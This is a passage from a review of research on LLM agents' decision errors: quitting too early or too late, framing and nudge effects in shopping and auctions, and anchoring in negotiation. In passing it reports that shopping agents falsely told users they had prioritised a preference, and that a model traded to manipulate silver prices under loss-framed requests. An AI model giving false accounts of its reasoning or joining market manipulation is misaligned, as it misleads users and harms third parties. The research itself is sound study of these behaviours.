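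Perhaps each model has a general readiness to stop, which helps on impossible tasks but hurts on others. Two benchmarks with different OpenAI models are weak evidence, but if this is right, the model that quits soonest would score best on a test made up entirely of impossible tasks. ImpasseBench guards against this by including temporary faults.

### Stopping short of a count

*Push Your Agent* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to find 10, 25, 50 or 100 items of a given kind in a software project, such as tests or documentation that matched a description. A program counted the distinct valid items, so it was clear whether an agent had stopped too soon. The table shows results for three OpenAI models, each run on 36 tasks in the same basic agent software.

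| Model | Reached the target | Stopped early | Ran out of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 8.3% | 0.0% | 91.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 30.6% | 8.3% | 61.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 16.7% | 58.3% | 25.0% |

The newest model stopped early most often. When agents ran out of steps, it was mostly because they kept resubmitting items that the program had already accepted. Forbidding GPT-5.4 to stop before reaching the target therefore only raised its successes from 6 to 8 of the 36 tasks when used alone. It succeeded on 28 when the software also kept track of submitted items and searched pages, skipped duplicates, and submitted suitable items that the agent had already seen.

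Losing track may also explain much of the early stopping, because an agent that doesn't know how many items it has found can't judge how far it is from the target. When Cai and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 a running record of its earlier actions and results, without forbidding it to stop, early stops fell from 21 to 10 and successes rose to 26.

Two commercial coding agents, Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 and Codex running GPT-5.4, did better but still failed most of the longest tasks. Each reached the target on seven of nine tasks that asked for 50 items, but on only three of nine that asked for 100. Telling them to keep a checklist didn't change either result. Some of the failures may not have been early stops, since an agent can also fail by repeating itself.

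None of this fits a strong sunk-cost tendency. A partial collection counts as a failure in these tasks, so an agent that overweighted past effort should be especially reluctant to quit after collecting half the items.

### Spending after the first warning

Benchmarks with planted faults show when an agent should have stopped, but not how much effort agents waste when no fault has been planted. *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) examined this waste in 165 runs on GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants. One agent coordinated two others, which searched for information and ran code. The software recorded warnings for signs such as repeated actions, a lack of new information and several tool failures in a row.

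Of the 165 runs, 67 ended without a usable answer, and 56 of those had triggered a warning. Among these 56, runs on the easiest questions used an average of 54.5% of their tokens after the first warning, compared with 63.8% for runs on the middle level and 46.8% for runs on the hardest.

A warning is weaker evidence than t\*, so these figures don't show what share of spending a sensible agent would have saved. Of the 83 runs that triggered a warning, 27 went on to produce a usable answer. Stopping every run at its first warning would have ended 56 failures sooner but lost 27 of the 98 usable answers. Some of those answers were presumably wrong, since only 12 of the 30 usable answers that Li and colleagues checked were correct. The runs were also short, with at most eight steps for the coordinating agent, so even half the tokens may represent only a few decisions.

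Stopping doomed runs automatically involves the same trade-off. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to predict failure from a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A classifier based on the agent's visible behaviour took two or three more rounds to reach its best accuracy, which was no higher than the activation classifier's after one round. The researchers then used the predictions to stop runs early, while limiting how many runs that would have succeeded were stopped.

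A system designed to keep 90% of successes saved 60.2% of tokens in the best case, a 7-billion-parameter model playing a crafting game. The saving fell to 45.0% when the target was 95%, and to 31.6% when it was 97%. Across the six combinations of model and task, the smallest saving at the 90% target was 24.7%. All three models were small, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters.

Whether a system that stops runs early is worth using depends on the value of a success. Suppose 100 runs cost $1 each and 40 of them would succeed. If the system saves 60% of the tokens but loses a tenth of the successes, it saves $60 and loses four successes. It is worth using only if each success is worth less than $15.

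If the classifier can often predict after one round that a run will fail, much of the waste comes from how the agent starts, before it has any past effort to bias it towards continuing. But the classifier learned from hundreds of finished runs, and the agent didn't have that evidence when it chose to continue. Judged against a reference policy, continuing after the first round may therefore not be an error.

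### Costly habits of coding agents

In *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 1,200 trajectories on 300 real repair tasks. They counted three behaviors: rereading code the agent had already retrieved, writing a new script almost identical to an earlier one, and rerunning the same tests without changing the repair. Depending on the model and the software around it, at least one of these behaviors appeared in 79% to 98% of tasks, and together they accounted for 6.9% to 22.8% of the cost.

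Most of this has little to do with refusing to quit. About half of Claude Code's repeated reading happened because a helper agent had read the code first and passed on only a summary. The surrounding software also made a large difference. With Sonnet 4.6 as the main model, the three habits made up 6.9% of the cost in Claude Code and 21.2% in Mini-SWE-Agent, a simpler program that works through typed commands. Claude Code's editing tool, for example, shows the updated code, so the agent has less need to read the file again.

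Of the three habits, rerunning tests comes closest to over-persistence. In one task, Claude Code ran the same test eight times in the same incorrect way and kept getting the same error. But agents also reran tests because they didn't know how a project's tests worked or because the output had been cut off. Only the third cause Hu and colleagues identify, which they call a progress stall, involves repeating a diagnosis that earlier results should have settled. All needless test runs made up at most 5.4% of the cost, so progress stalls made up less. Agents may have wasted more by trying one new repair after another on a hopeless approach, which none of the three habits would capture.

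Hu and colleagues reduced this waste by giving agents seven general instructions, including to reuse existing scripts, rerun tests only after a change or new evidence, and break out of unproductive loops. The instructions cut costs by 7.9% to 41.7% in six of eight settings, usually with little change in the share of tasks solved. This is consistent with the effect of the handoff instruction in ImpasseBench, and suggests that some wasteful persistence is a default that a prompt can change.

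### Endless loops in the program

An agent can also run indefinitely because of a programming mistake. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that could keep calling a model or tool with no effective limit. They confirmed 68 such defects in 47 projects, about 0.7% of those searched. Because they found the defects by reading code rather than watching agents run, the count doesn't measure how often agents actually get stuck in endless loops.

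In one project, a program asks a model for a plan and tries to parse the reply. If parsing fails, the program discards the error and asks again, with no limit on retries or time. The model never chooses to continue, because the program calls it again whatever the model might have concluded about its chances. From outside, though, this looks like an agent that refuses to abandon a failing approach.

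In 26 of the 68 cases, whether the loop ends depends on the model's output, for instance on whether it stops requesting tools. A model with good judgment would usually get out of such a loop and a repetitive one might not, so the bill reflects both the defect and the model's behaviour. Hou and colleagues excluded agents that merely fail to make progress when nothing in the code reveals it. Before attributing a high bill or a long trajectory to a decision error, someone therefore has to check whether the agent had a chance to stop.

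## Framing when agents bid, buy and choose

In tests that used written questions, framing effects ranged from none to a complete reversal, depending on the model and the prompt. Bidding and shopping tasks are better tests because the agent's choice has consequences within the task, and the experimenters sometimes know which choice was best. In these tasks, the order in which a shop displays its products can lead an agent to make much worse purchases. There is much less evidence that describing the same outcome as a gain or a loss has a similarly harmful effect.

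### Wording, emphasis and nudges

Researchers use the word "framing" for several different manipulations. Suppose an agent is choosing a laptop for a user:

| Manipulation | Example | What the agent could learn from the change |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent wording | "90% of buyers keep this laptop" becomes "10% of buyers return this laptop" | Nothing |
| Emphasis | The listing describes the long battery life instead of the low weight | A different true fact |
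| Nudge | The shop lists the laptop first, preselects it or marks it as a best seller | Perhaps something, since best sellers may be better |

A framing effect in the strict sense occurs only when equivalent wordings lead to different choices. If the emphasis changes or a badge appears, the agent may reasonably choose differently. To call that choice an error, the experimenters have to show that the agent already had the relevant facts or that one product was clearly best.

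### Gain and loss wording

The study with the most models, *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), gave 82 models from 11 families a survival vote, 20 times per version. Everyone alive picks A or B. Those who pick A always survive, and those who pick B die unless more than half pick B. One version states outright that choosing A means survival. The other states that everyone survives if more than half choose B, and the reader has to work out that A is always safe. Because the versions differ in which facts they state, the study doesn't quite test gain and loss wording. Models chose B in 4.3% of runs on the first version and 68.8% on the second.

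The shift ranged from 10 percentage points in DeepSeek's models to 100 in Mistral's. Claude models often gave no usable answer, but their usable answers were all A in the first version (210 of 210) and all B in the second (200 of 200).

This effect is very large, but it isn't clearly an error. The two versions put different facts up front, so the manipulation is closer to a change in emphasis. The outcome also depends on how other people vote, and they presumably read the same text. A reader who expects the second version to draw many people to B has some reason to join them, because one more vote might save them. Although the title refers to agents, each model answers a single question, so this is a vignette. In the second version, the share choosing B was 25.4% in replies with visible reasoning and 81.1% in replies without it. Wang and Zhang didn't assign reasoning at random, so other differences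 between the models may explain part of that gap.

Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, kept the outcomes equivalent and let the models read about the options before choosing, as a working agent would. They used four scenarios: a disease outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. The safe option saved a third of what was at stake, and the gamble saved everything or nothing. Depending on the condition, the model could open at most two, three or four of seven information cards, on matters such as cost, timing and side effects, or had no cards at all.

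The table shows how many percentage points lower the share of safe choices was under loss wording than under gain wording.

| Model | No cards | 2 cards | 3 cards | 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

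Reading the cards seems to help most of these models, but most of the cards gave reasons to avoid the gamble. Under gain wording, the models already chose the safe option at least 83% of the time, so a new reason to play safe could raise the share of safe choices far more under loss wording. That would shrink the gap even if the wording influenced the models as much as before. Reading also didn't help every model, since GPT-4o-mini's gap was slightly larger with four cards than with none.

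All six models answered without extended reasoning. According to Chandramouli and Gernand's summary, *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compared 20 models on risky choices and found that gain and loss wording affected conversational models but not reasoning models. Most agents that companies now deploy reason before acting, so the large gaps in the table may overstate how much framing affects them.

A simple change that can reduce framing effects is to state the probabilities of both the good and the bad outcome. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) tested seven models on requests for high-stakes advice, describing the same risk as either the chance of a good outcome or the chance of a bad one. Switching the wording changed the type of recommendation in 34.2% of matched comparisons. When the prompt gave both probabilities, that fell to 6.7%. A developer who controls what an agent's tools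 return could do the same, for instance by reporting that 90% of deliveries arrive on time and 10% arrive late.

### Auctions with a right bid

The choices in those scenarios are mostly matters of taste, so only the inconsistency counts as an error. *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) used a second-price auction, where each bid's error can be measured. Three bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid.

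In this auction, a bidder's best bid is what the item is worth to them. Suppose a bidder values the item at $30. If the highest rival bid is $20, any bid above $20 wins and earns a $10 profit. Bidding $25 instead of $30 changes the result only if the highest rival bid is between $25 and $30. If it is $28, the bidder misses a $2 profit. Bidding $35 changes the result only if the highest rival bid is between $30 and $35. If it is $33, the bidder wins the item but loses $3. A bid of $30 is therefore never worse than any other bid, and the error in any bid is that bid minus the item's value to the bidder.

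Zhu and colleagues drew each bidder's value at random from $0 to $49 and tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B. They chose older models because these still make mistakes. With the standard rules, the models bid an average of $2.67 too low. The average was $3.44 too low under loss wording and $2.51 too low under gain wording.

Those differences could easily be due to chance. The average absolute error was $3.73 under loss wording, $3.06 under gain wording and $3.13 in the comparison runs. Neither change was close to significant after Zhu and colleagues corrected for the number of prompts they tested.

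Such an error also costs little. If both rivals bid truthfully, a bidder with a value of $30 can expect a profit of about $3.75. Bidding $2.67 too low reduces that by roughly 8 cents, and bidding $3.44 too low by roughly 14 cents, because the highest rival bid seldom falls between the low bid and $30. But some bids were off by $10 to $20, and bidding $15 too low would lose about half the expected profit.

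The two prompts also differed in more than wording. The loss version gave bidders an initial sum of money and told them to think carefully about what they might lose. The gain version told bidders they couldn't lose money, which is untrue for anyone who bids above their value.

A plainer rewording had a much larger effect on a newer model. Zhu and colleagues restated the same payment rule as a "price to win", set by the highest bid from any other player. Claude Sonnet 5 went from bidding exactly its value to missing it by $8.70 on average. Many of its plans used the best strategy for a different auction, in which winners pay their own bids. With three bidders, that strategy is to bid two-thirds of the value, or $20 for a value of $30. In the actual auction, against rivals who bid their true values, it reduces expected profit by about a quarter. Gemini 2.5 Flash also did worse, while GPT-5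 and GPT-5 mini continued to bid correctly.

This wording effect occurs with identical payoffs but does not involve gains and losses. Claude misidentified the auction. In the four older models, explaining once that the bid determines whether a bidder wins, not what the winner pays, cut the average error from $3.20 to $1.95. For an agent that bids, stating the rules clearly seems to matter more than whether the prompt is worded in terms of winning or losing money.

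### Emphasis on different facts

In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) used 24,070 two-option dilemmas to test the effects of emphasis. The dilemmas covered moral choices, medical triage, US Supreme Court cases and conflicting personal obligations. They recorded which option a model preferred and then rewrote the text to favour the other one. Some rewrites retold the situation in terms of different values. Others gave the rejected option short-term consequences and the preferred option long-term ones, or described the rejected option more vividly. For comparison, the researchers paraphrased the text without trying to favour either option.

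The table gives the range of average results for three small models, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B.

| Rewrite | Decisions that changed | Decisions that changed after a plain paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Different values | 36–47% | 18–22% |
| Short term against long term | 23–38% | 16–23% |
| More vivid description | 9–17% | 11–19% |

Hwang and colleagues report that framing changed 28.6% of decisions on average. Plain paraphrases changed about 18%, so emphasis explains only about 10 points of that figure. Vivid description adds nothing to the effect of paraphrasing, but rewrites that stress different values still add a substantial amount.

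It is less clear that the facts stayed the same. In one example, a post with "harmful ideology" becomes either unsafe for people or a contested idea that raises an open debate. A moderator could reasonably remove a harmful post and leave up a contested one. Timing can also matter, particularly in medical triage, where a patient who needs help now should often come before one who will need it in months. Llama's decisions under the time-based rewrites changed most in triage (78.8%, against 42.2% after a paraphrase), so some of those changes may have been good judgment.

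The proposed remedy, VALIGN, gives the model a stable set of values to refer to and shifts its internal activations towards choices that fit them. It also removes the components of those activations that respond to timing and vividness. Hwang and colleagues found that with VALIGN the model changed its decisions less often under every kind of rewrite. The prompt instructions and earlier steering methods they tried did not help and sometimes made the problem worse. VALIGN requires access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a closed model can't use it. Suppressing sensitivity to timing would also be a poor idea in any task where timing matters.

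### Defaults and badges

A group at MIT and Dartmouth has run the main experiments on nudges. In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) adapted a game that psychologists had designed for people. The player chooses one of several baskets containing different quantities of each prize. If prize A is worth 10 points and prize B is worth 20, a basket with five of A and four of B is worth 130 points. The quantities start out hidden, and in most versions the player loses 2 points for each one they reveal.

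In half of the games in one experiment, the player could accept a default basket, the one with the most prizes in total. The default raised people's average score from 160.9 to 174.9. GPT-4o mini scored 143.0 without the default and 179.5 with it. GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3 Haiku also scored 179.5 with the default, presumably because all four models accepted it every time.

So these models responded to the default more than people did, and earned more as a result. Accepting the default was a good policy in this game, but it would be a bad one if the default came from a seller trying to get rid of a product. Another nudge, which Cherep and colleagues call highlighting, reduced the charge for revealing one prize's quantities from 3 points to 1. An agent that looks at those quantities first is responding sensibly to the lower charge.

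*AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* (Cherep et al., 2026), the later version of this work, reports that nudges moved models further than they moved people, towards both better and worse results. Some newer reasoning models were about as sensitive as people in some configurations, but not consistently, and the extra reasoning used a lot of computing power.

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that shop online. The researchers' software, ABxLab, alters web pages before an agent reads them. The agent has two similar products open in separate tabs and must put one in the cart. On some runs, ABxLab adds a nudge under one product's title, such as a claim that it is a best seller or an expert's top pick. The researchers ran more than 80,000 trials on 17 models and had 30 people make the same kinds of choices. A nudge changed people's choices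 by 9.9 percentage points on average. For agents, the largest effect across nudges, prices, ratings and order was more than 90 points.

But much of this may not be error. The lines that Cherep and colleagues label "negative framing" describe real drawbacks, either that a newer version exists or that the product can't be returned. "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" halves the price per item. The agent in the main experiment is also given no information about the user's preferences, so neither product is the right answer.

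The size of the effect is also hard to interpret. In some trials, the two products had the same rating and price. If an agent sees no other difference between them, even a faint hint that one is better should decide every choice. Adding the hint could then shift its choices by tens of percentage points even if the agent gives the hint little weight. A fairer test would put the badge on a product that is clearly worse for the user.

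### Shops that favour another product

In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) ran that test in nine imitation marketplaces. They wrote shopping requests that each have exactly one best product, such as the cheapest laptop that meets certain requirements. Each marketplace has a neutral version and a version that steers shoppers towards other products chosen at random. The second version uses eight common practices, including sponsored slots, biased ranking, discounts, popularity claims and *drip pricing*, which reveals part of the price only later. The products, prices and facts are the same in both versions, and the agent can find all of them before it buys.

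Across five model families and 52 tasks, agents bought the best product in 78.6% of runs in the neutral shops and 17.3% in the steering ones. The best of the five, GPT-5.6 Sol at low reasoning effort, fell from 91.0% to 53.8%.

Li and colleagues also tested each practice separately in their general store, where Sol at low effort chose correctly every time without steering. Sponsored slots alone reduced its success rate to 63.3%, biased ranking to 75.0% and drip pricing to 83.3%. Each of the other five practices, including badges and popularity claims, lowered it by at most 10 percentage points. Sol was therefore most vulnerable to practices that control what an agent sees first and when it learns the price.

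In another experiment, Li and colleagues moved one inferior product into a sponsored slot near the top of the results. Before the move, the agent opened the product's page in 45 of 60 runs and never bought it. Afterward, it opened the page in all 60 runs and bought the product in 48. Li and colleagues conclude that a prominent position changes how an agent treats a product it has seen, but the counts are also consistent with the agent opening this product earlier than before, finding it acceptable and ending its search.

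In the largest shop, which had 2,112 products on 88 pages of results, Sol at high reasoning effort bought the best product in 90.0% of neutral runs and in none of 50 steered runs. Every steered run ended on the first page with a product that met the requirements but wasn't the best. Sol stopped too early in these runs, since the request asked for the best product and nothing prevented further searching. The high neutral score doesn't show that Sol normally searches thoroughly, because an unbiased ranking may have made the best product easier to find.

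The scoring treats buying the second-lightest laptop the same as buying a very heavy one, so the success rates don't show how much the user loses. The rates were also measured in shops that use all eight practices at once, which Li and colleagues describe as a stress test.

Agents also changed their choices when Li and colleagues reversed the order of two preferences in the user's request. The user wanted, for example, a light laptop with a long battery life, and gave neither priority. Agents bought whichever inspected product was best on the first preference in 45 of 50 runs with one order, and in 41 of 50 with the order reversed. This is an effect of emphasis, and a person might also take the first item as the more important one. But the agents falsely stated in their explanations that the user had prioritised it.

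More reasoning raised Sol's success in the general store with all eight practices on, from 51.7% at low effort to 90.0% at high effort. Li and colleagues also built software that made the agent write down the user's requirements before browsing. Before the agent bought anything, the software offered it a tool for checking whether it had searched enough and settled the important facts. In the largest shop, this raised Sol's success from 0% to 80.0%, while the same advice in a prompt raised it only to 13.3%. The checking tool alone reached 66.7%, and the written requirements alone 6.7%. Most of the failures therefore came from when the agent stopped and what it had checked by then. In the general store, runs with a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Terra, took 2.6 times as long with the software.

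### Loss wording in a long task

*A Push Down the Mountain* (Margolin, 2026) is the closest published test of gain and loss wording in a long run. Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, plays a silver trader at Deutsche Bank in a simulation based on a real price-fixing lawsuit. Each run covers 46 dated chats and five days of trading. A trader at UBS asks six times for help pushing the price of silver up or down. The model should refuse, because this is market manipulation.

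Margolin varied the UBS trader's messages and ran each version ten times. In the neutral version of the first message, the trader just asks for help pushing the price of silver down. The loss version adds that both banks are "underwater" if the price stays up, and the gain version adds that both come out ahead if it drops. Gemma traded in the requested direction on 3 of 60 requests with neutral wording, 6 of 60 with gain wording and 15 of 60 with loss wording.

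The result did not hold for Ministral 3 14B, which complied with 27% of neutral requests, 20% of gain-worded ones and 23% of loss-worded ones. This second test used only five runs per version, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

The versions aren't strictly equivalent either. Being underwater already is a different claim from coming out ahead later, and it may be false. In one example that Margolin prints, the version also says that both banks are underwater, but the agent's own desk held no silver. An agent that checked its position would have known that it had no loss to avoid.

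Margolin's most useful finding for test design is that the effect of framing builds up over messages. He replayed saved runs and estimated the probability that Gemma's next order would favor UBS. Rewording only the latest request as a loss raised the estimate from 18.3% to 29.7%, while rewording only the earlier messages raised it to 43.5%. A test with a single question would miss most of that effect.

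In another experiment, the bank's own management told the agent that its desk had lost or made $4 million. Before the first chat of the day, the agent traded about 349,000 ounces after news of a loss and 217,000 after news of a profit, compared with 18,000 after a neutral memo. This news is closer to a message about the agent's own resources, but a loss and a profit are different facts, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of wording.

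No published study appears to have reworded an agent's own budget, deadline or reward as a gain or a loss, with the amounts unchanged, during a long task with tools. This case is the closest to deployment, where the software around an agent often reports how much of a budget remains. For example, after 50 of its 80 steps, a coding agent might read either that it has 30 steps left or that it has used 50. The second message draws attention to past effort, so it could also bring out a sunk-cost error if the agent is prone to one.

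## First offers and concessions in negotiation

In the previous tests, the shops set the prices and the agent could only buy or keep looking. An agent that haggles also has to judge the other side's offers, and the first offer may move the final price towards it. Several experiments test negotiating agents for this effect, called anchoring. It differs from escalation of commitment because it can affect a buyer that hasn't yet put anything into the deal. A higher opening price tends to raise the price that agents agree on, though often for reasons that could be sensible. Researchers have hardly tested negotiating agents for escalation.

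### How a simulated negotiation works

One model plays the seller and another plays the buyer. Each usually has a private limit, which is the lowest price the seller may accept or the highest the buyer may pay. They take turns making offers until one accepts, one walks away, or the rounds run out. If the buyer's limit is above the seller's, any price in between leaves both better off than no deal. They should walk away if the buyer's limit is below the seller's.

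To compare negotiations with different limits, researchers can convert each price to a common scale:

normalised price = (price − seller's limit) ÷ (buyer's limit − seller's limit)

If the seller's limit is 40 and the buyer's is 100, an opening offer of 85 scores (85 − 40) ÷ (100 − 40), or 0.75. A deal at 70 scores 0.5, which splits the gain equally. A deal that scores 0 gives the whole gain to the buyer, and one that scores 1 gives it all to the seller. If a deal scores below 0 or above 1, one of them broke its limit.

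### Changing the opening price

The simplest test of anchoring is to change only the opening price. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026) had sellers open at $550 or $520 for a camera, and also had the buyer open. The table shows the average price paid.

| Buyer | Seller opens at $550 | Seller opens at $520 | Buyer opens |
|---|---|---|---|
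| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $444.60 | $432.10 | $422.60 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | $470.20 | $455.40 | $434.70 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $481.40 | $476.00 | $485.60 |

Raising the opening offer by $30 raised the final price by $5 to $15. The averages have no margins of error, so the smallest differences could be noise. The models are also very old. *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2025) included the same table a year earlier.

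In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave a seller and a buyer target prices for 161 items from an online classifieds dataset and ran 322 negotiations per condition. In one condition, they told the seller to open above its target but let it choose the price. In one example, a GPT-4o seller had a target of $2,550 for an apartment and a GPT-4o buyer had a target of $1,530. Without the instruction, the seller opened at $2,550 and the two settled on $2,150. With it, the seller opened at $2,750 and the two settled on $2,450.

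Telling the seller to open high made buyers worse off with all four models tested. The instruction may also have made the seller bargain harder after the first offer, so the study measures the effect of a selling strategy and not just of a high first offer.

Takenami and colleagues examined 50 pairs of GPT-4o negotiations. In 32 pairs, the buyer reported more satisfaction when the seller had opened with a high price. The researchers suggest that the buyer counted talking the seller down as a success.

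### Openings that predict the deal

Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Rationality* that anchoring persists in more capable models. They had copies of the same model negotiate 100 times, with the seller's limit drawn from 20 to 40 and the buyer's from 60 to 80. The correlation between the normalised opening offer and the normalised deal was 0.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, where 1 means the two always rank in the same order.

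These strong correlations can't measure anchoring because the sellers chose their own openings, and a seller that opened high may also have held out for more. The normalised scale creates a second problem because it scores the opening and the deal against the same limits. Suppose every seller opens at 50 and every deal closes at 45, whatever the limits. With limits of 20 and 60, the opening scores 0.75 and the deal 0.63. With limits of 40 and 80, they score 0.25 and 0.13. The scores rise and fall together even though the opening price never changes. Across the limits in this study, that alone would produce a correlation above 0.9. The example is close to what happened, since the sellers' openings clustered heavily at 50 and other multiples of five.

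*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) avoids the scale problem by comparing prices in dollars. Its agents negotiated a car's price along with nine other terms, such as colour, warranty and delivery date. Each agent had a private weight for each term. In 123 negotiations over a sedan, the final price followed the first proposed price closely and had little to do with either side's weight on price. This makes it less likely that the opening mattered only because it reflected the agents' priorities. But the agents chose their own openings, so differences in how hard they bargained could explain part of the link.

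### Whether reasoning helps

Takenami and colleagues also tested different buyers against the same seller. They scored each deal at 1 if the buyer paid its target price and 0 if it paid its limit. The table shows how much the average score fell when the seller opened high.

| Buyer | Buyer not warned | Buyer warned about the tactic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| o1 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.41 | 0.20 |
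| QwQ 32B | 0.26 | 0.00 |

Of the two reasoning models, QwQ lost less than Qwen2.5, the model it is based on, with or without a warning, while OpenAI's o1 lost less than GPT-4o only when warned. In the apartment example, where the two targets are $1,020 apart, a fall of 0.38 is about $270.

Unwarned GPT-4o buyers in this study averaged −0.41 against sellers that opened high. A negative score would normally mean that the buyers paid more than their limits, but these agents were never shown any limits. The researchers calculated the limits from the target prices for scoring.

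Ríos and colleagues conclude that better reasoning doesn't remove anchoring, and both models that Cosentino and colleagues tested, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, reason before each offer. This conflicts less with Takenami and colleagues' results than it seems to. Takenami and colleagues measured whether reasoning reduces anchoring, and even QwQ lost 0.26 when it wasn't warned. The other two studies looked for anchoring in capable models but didn't test them with reasoning switched off. No study appears to have given a current model the same fixed opening offer with and without reasoning.

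### When a first offer is evidence

A buyer that lets the seller's first offer influence its bids may be using information well. Suppose a buyer can pay up to 100, and the seller's minimum price is equally likely to be 40 or 70. If sellers with a minimum of 40 usually open at 80 and those with a minimum of 70 usually open at 95, a buyer that receives a first offer of 95 should expect to pay at least 70. If all sellers open at 95, the buyer learns nothing about the minimum and should bargain as it would have without the offer.

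*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) used a supply-chain game in which only the buyer knew whether demand would average 80 units or 40. Buyers who moved first revealed this in their opening requests, which averaged 77.8 units when demand was high and 41.6 when it was low. The correlation between opening and final quantities was 0.91, the same as Gemini's in the anchoring study, but here most of it presumably came from buyers asking for what they needed.

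Following an opening offer isn't necessarily an error, even when the offer was set at random. A buyer who doesn't know that experimenters chose the $550 could reasonably take it as a sign that the camera cost the seller more. In a better test, the buyer would know the seller's limit or know that a coin toss decided the opening. The warned buyers in Takenami's study come closest, because they knew the seller was opening high as a tactic and so had reason to discount the number. QwQ lost nothing on average, while GPT-4o lost nearly as much as it had without the warning. GPT-4o's result is the best evidence here of a real anchoring error, though the model may also have given way to a tougher seller.

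In markets with several participants, an agent can also misuse a first offer by not looking further after receiving it. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) describes an untrained model acting as a seller with three potential buyers, whose opening bids all fell between $9.00 and $10.50 regardless of their budgets. The model pursued the buyer who bid $10.50, whose budget was $25.40, and never negotiated with another whose budget was $40.11. The small difference in bids did not indicate who could pay more, and asking all three would have taken only a few more messages. This is one transcript, chosen to illustrate the problem.

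In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market where agents request services from businesses, models took the first proposal they received in 60% to 100% of cases. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 100% in some conditions. Taking the first proposal does no harm if later ones are no better, but an agent that never waits can't find out whether they are. The error is closer to stopping the search too early than to anchoring.

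*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) also found that one side's first offer in a trading market, whether from buyers or sellers, drew the other side's opening offers towards it, even though the rules did not require this. The effect was extreme in the larger GPT model. Again, the first offer may have been the only evidence anyone had of a price.

### Giving up too much

Agents can also lose money through their concessions. In Oh and colleagues' experiments, one GPT-4o-mini buyer offered $480 for an item, lowered its offer to $475 and then $450, and later went back to $480 and closed the deal. People rarely lower an offer they have already made, and the buyer gained nothing by doing so.

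A seller that knows more about the buyer can concede more. When Cosentino and colleagues told only the seller what the buyer cared about, the buyer's average score rose from 0.65 to 0.72, on a scale where 0 is the walk-away point and 1 is the agent's ideal deal. The seller's average score fell from 0.45 to 0.40, though that drop could be due to chance. Sellers tended to give buyers what they wanted without asking for much in return. Making agents write down what they would give and demand before each offer didn't make the final deals more efficient.

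*TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in 1,800 negotiations each against a scripted opponent, so differences in results came from the agents. When a deal was possible, GPT-5.5 reached one 99.2% of the time but kept only 61% of the available gain in those deals. Claude Opus 4.6 kept 70%. A simple program that moved 30% of the remaining distance to its limit with each offer kept 39%. All 13 models did worse when the opponent's messages gave useful clues to its attitude than when they gave few. Zhang and colleagues think that friendly messages led agents to concede too much.

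Concessions are harder to judge without a reference policy. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) had people and models negotiate a price between limits of $225,000 and $235,000. People opened close to the middle, while the models playing buyers opened at $225,000, which the paper treats as a failure to assert value. But $225,000 is the best possible price for a buyer, so it could be a strong opening. Two of the models tended to settle at that price whether they were buying or selling, which is a poor result for a seller.

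No published experiment appears to compare gain and loss wording in a price negotiation between agents. In Zhu and colleagues' sealed-bid auctions, bids fell slightly further below the right amount under loss wording, though the difference could be due to chance. In Margolin's silver-trading simulation, loss wording made one model more willing to join in market manipulation, but the task didn't involve negotiating a price. The effect shrank by about six percentage points with each later request. The requests always came in the same order, so this could be because the agent became less sensitive to the wording or because the later requests were harder to go along with.

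### Going past a limit and refusing to leave

Most cases of an agent paying more than its limit have simpler explanations than escalation. In a third of the TERMS-Bench negotiations, no price was acceptable to both sides. The scripted opponent never broke its limit, so a deal could happen only if the agent broke its own. Twelve of the 13 models never made such a deal, and Qwen3.6-Plus made one in 600. This doesn't show that the agents left promptly, because a negotiation could also end when the opponent walked away or the rounds ran out.

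Weaker models sometimes make bad deals. Liang and Xu told agents to reject any contract that would lose money, but one side accepted a loss in 36.2% of GPT-4o-mini's negotiations and 20.0% of Qwen2.5-14B's. The rate was 2.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and close to zero for the six stronger models. In 109 of 138 cases, the buyer agreed to pay more than its expected revenue, which is harder to work out than the seller's costs. Weaker models did best when negotiations ended quickly. Escalation could explain this, but a longer negotiation also gives a model more chances to miscalculate.

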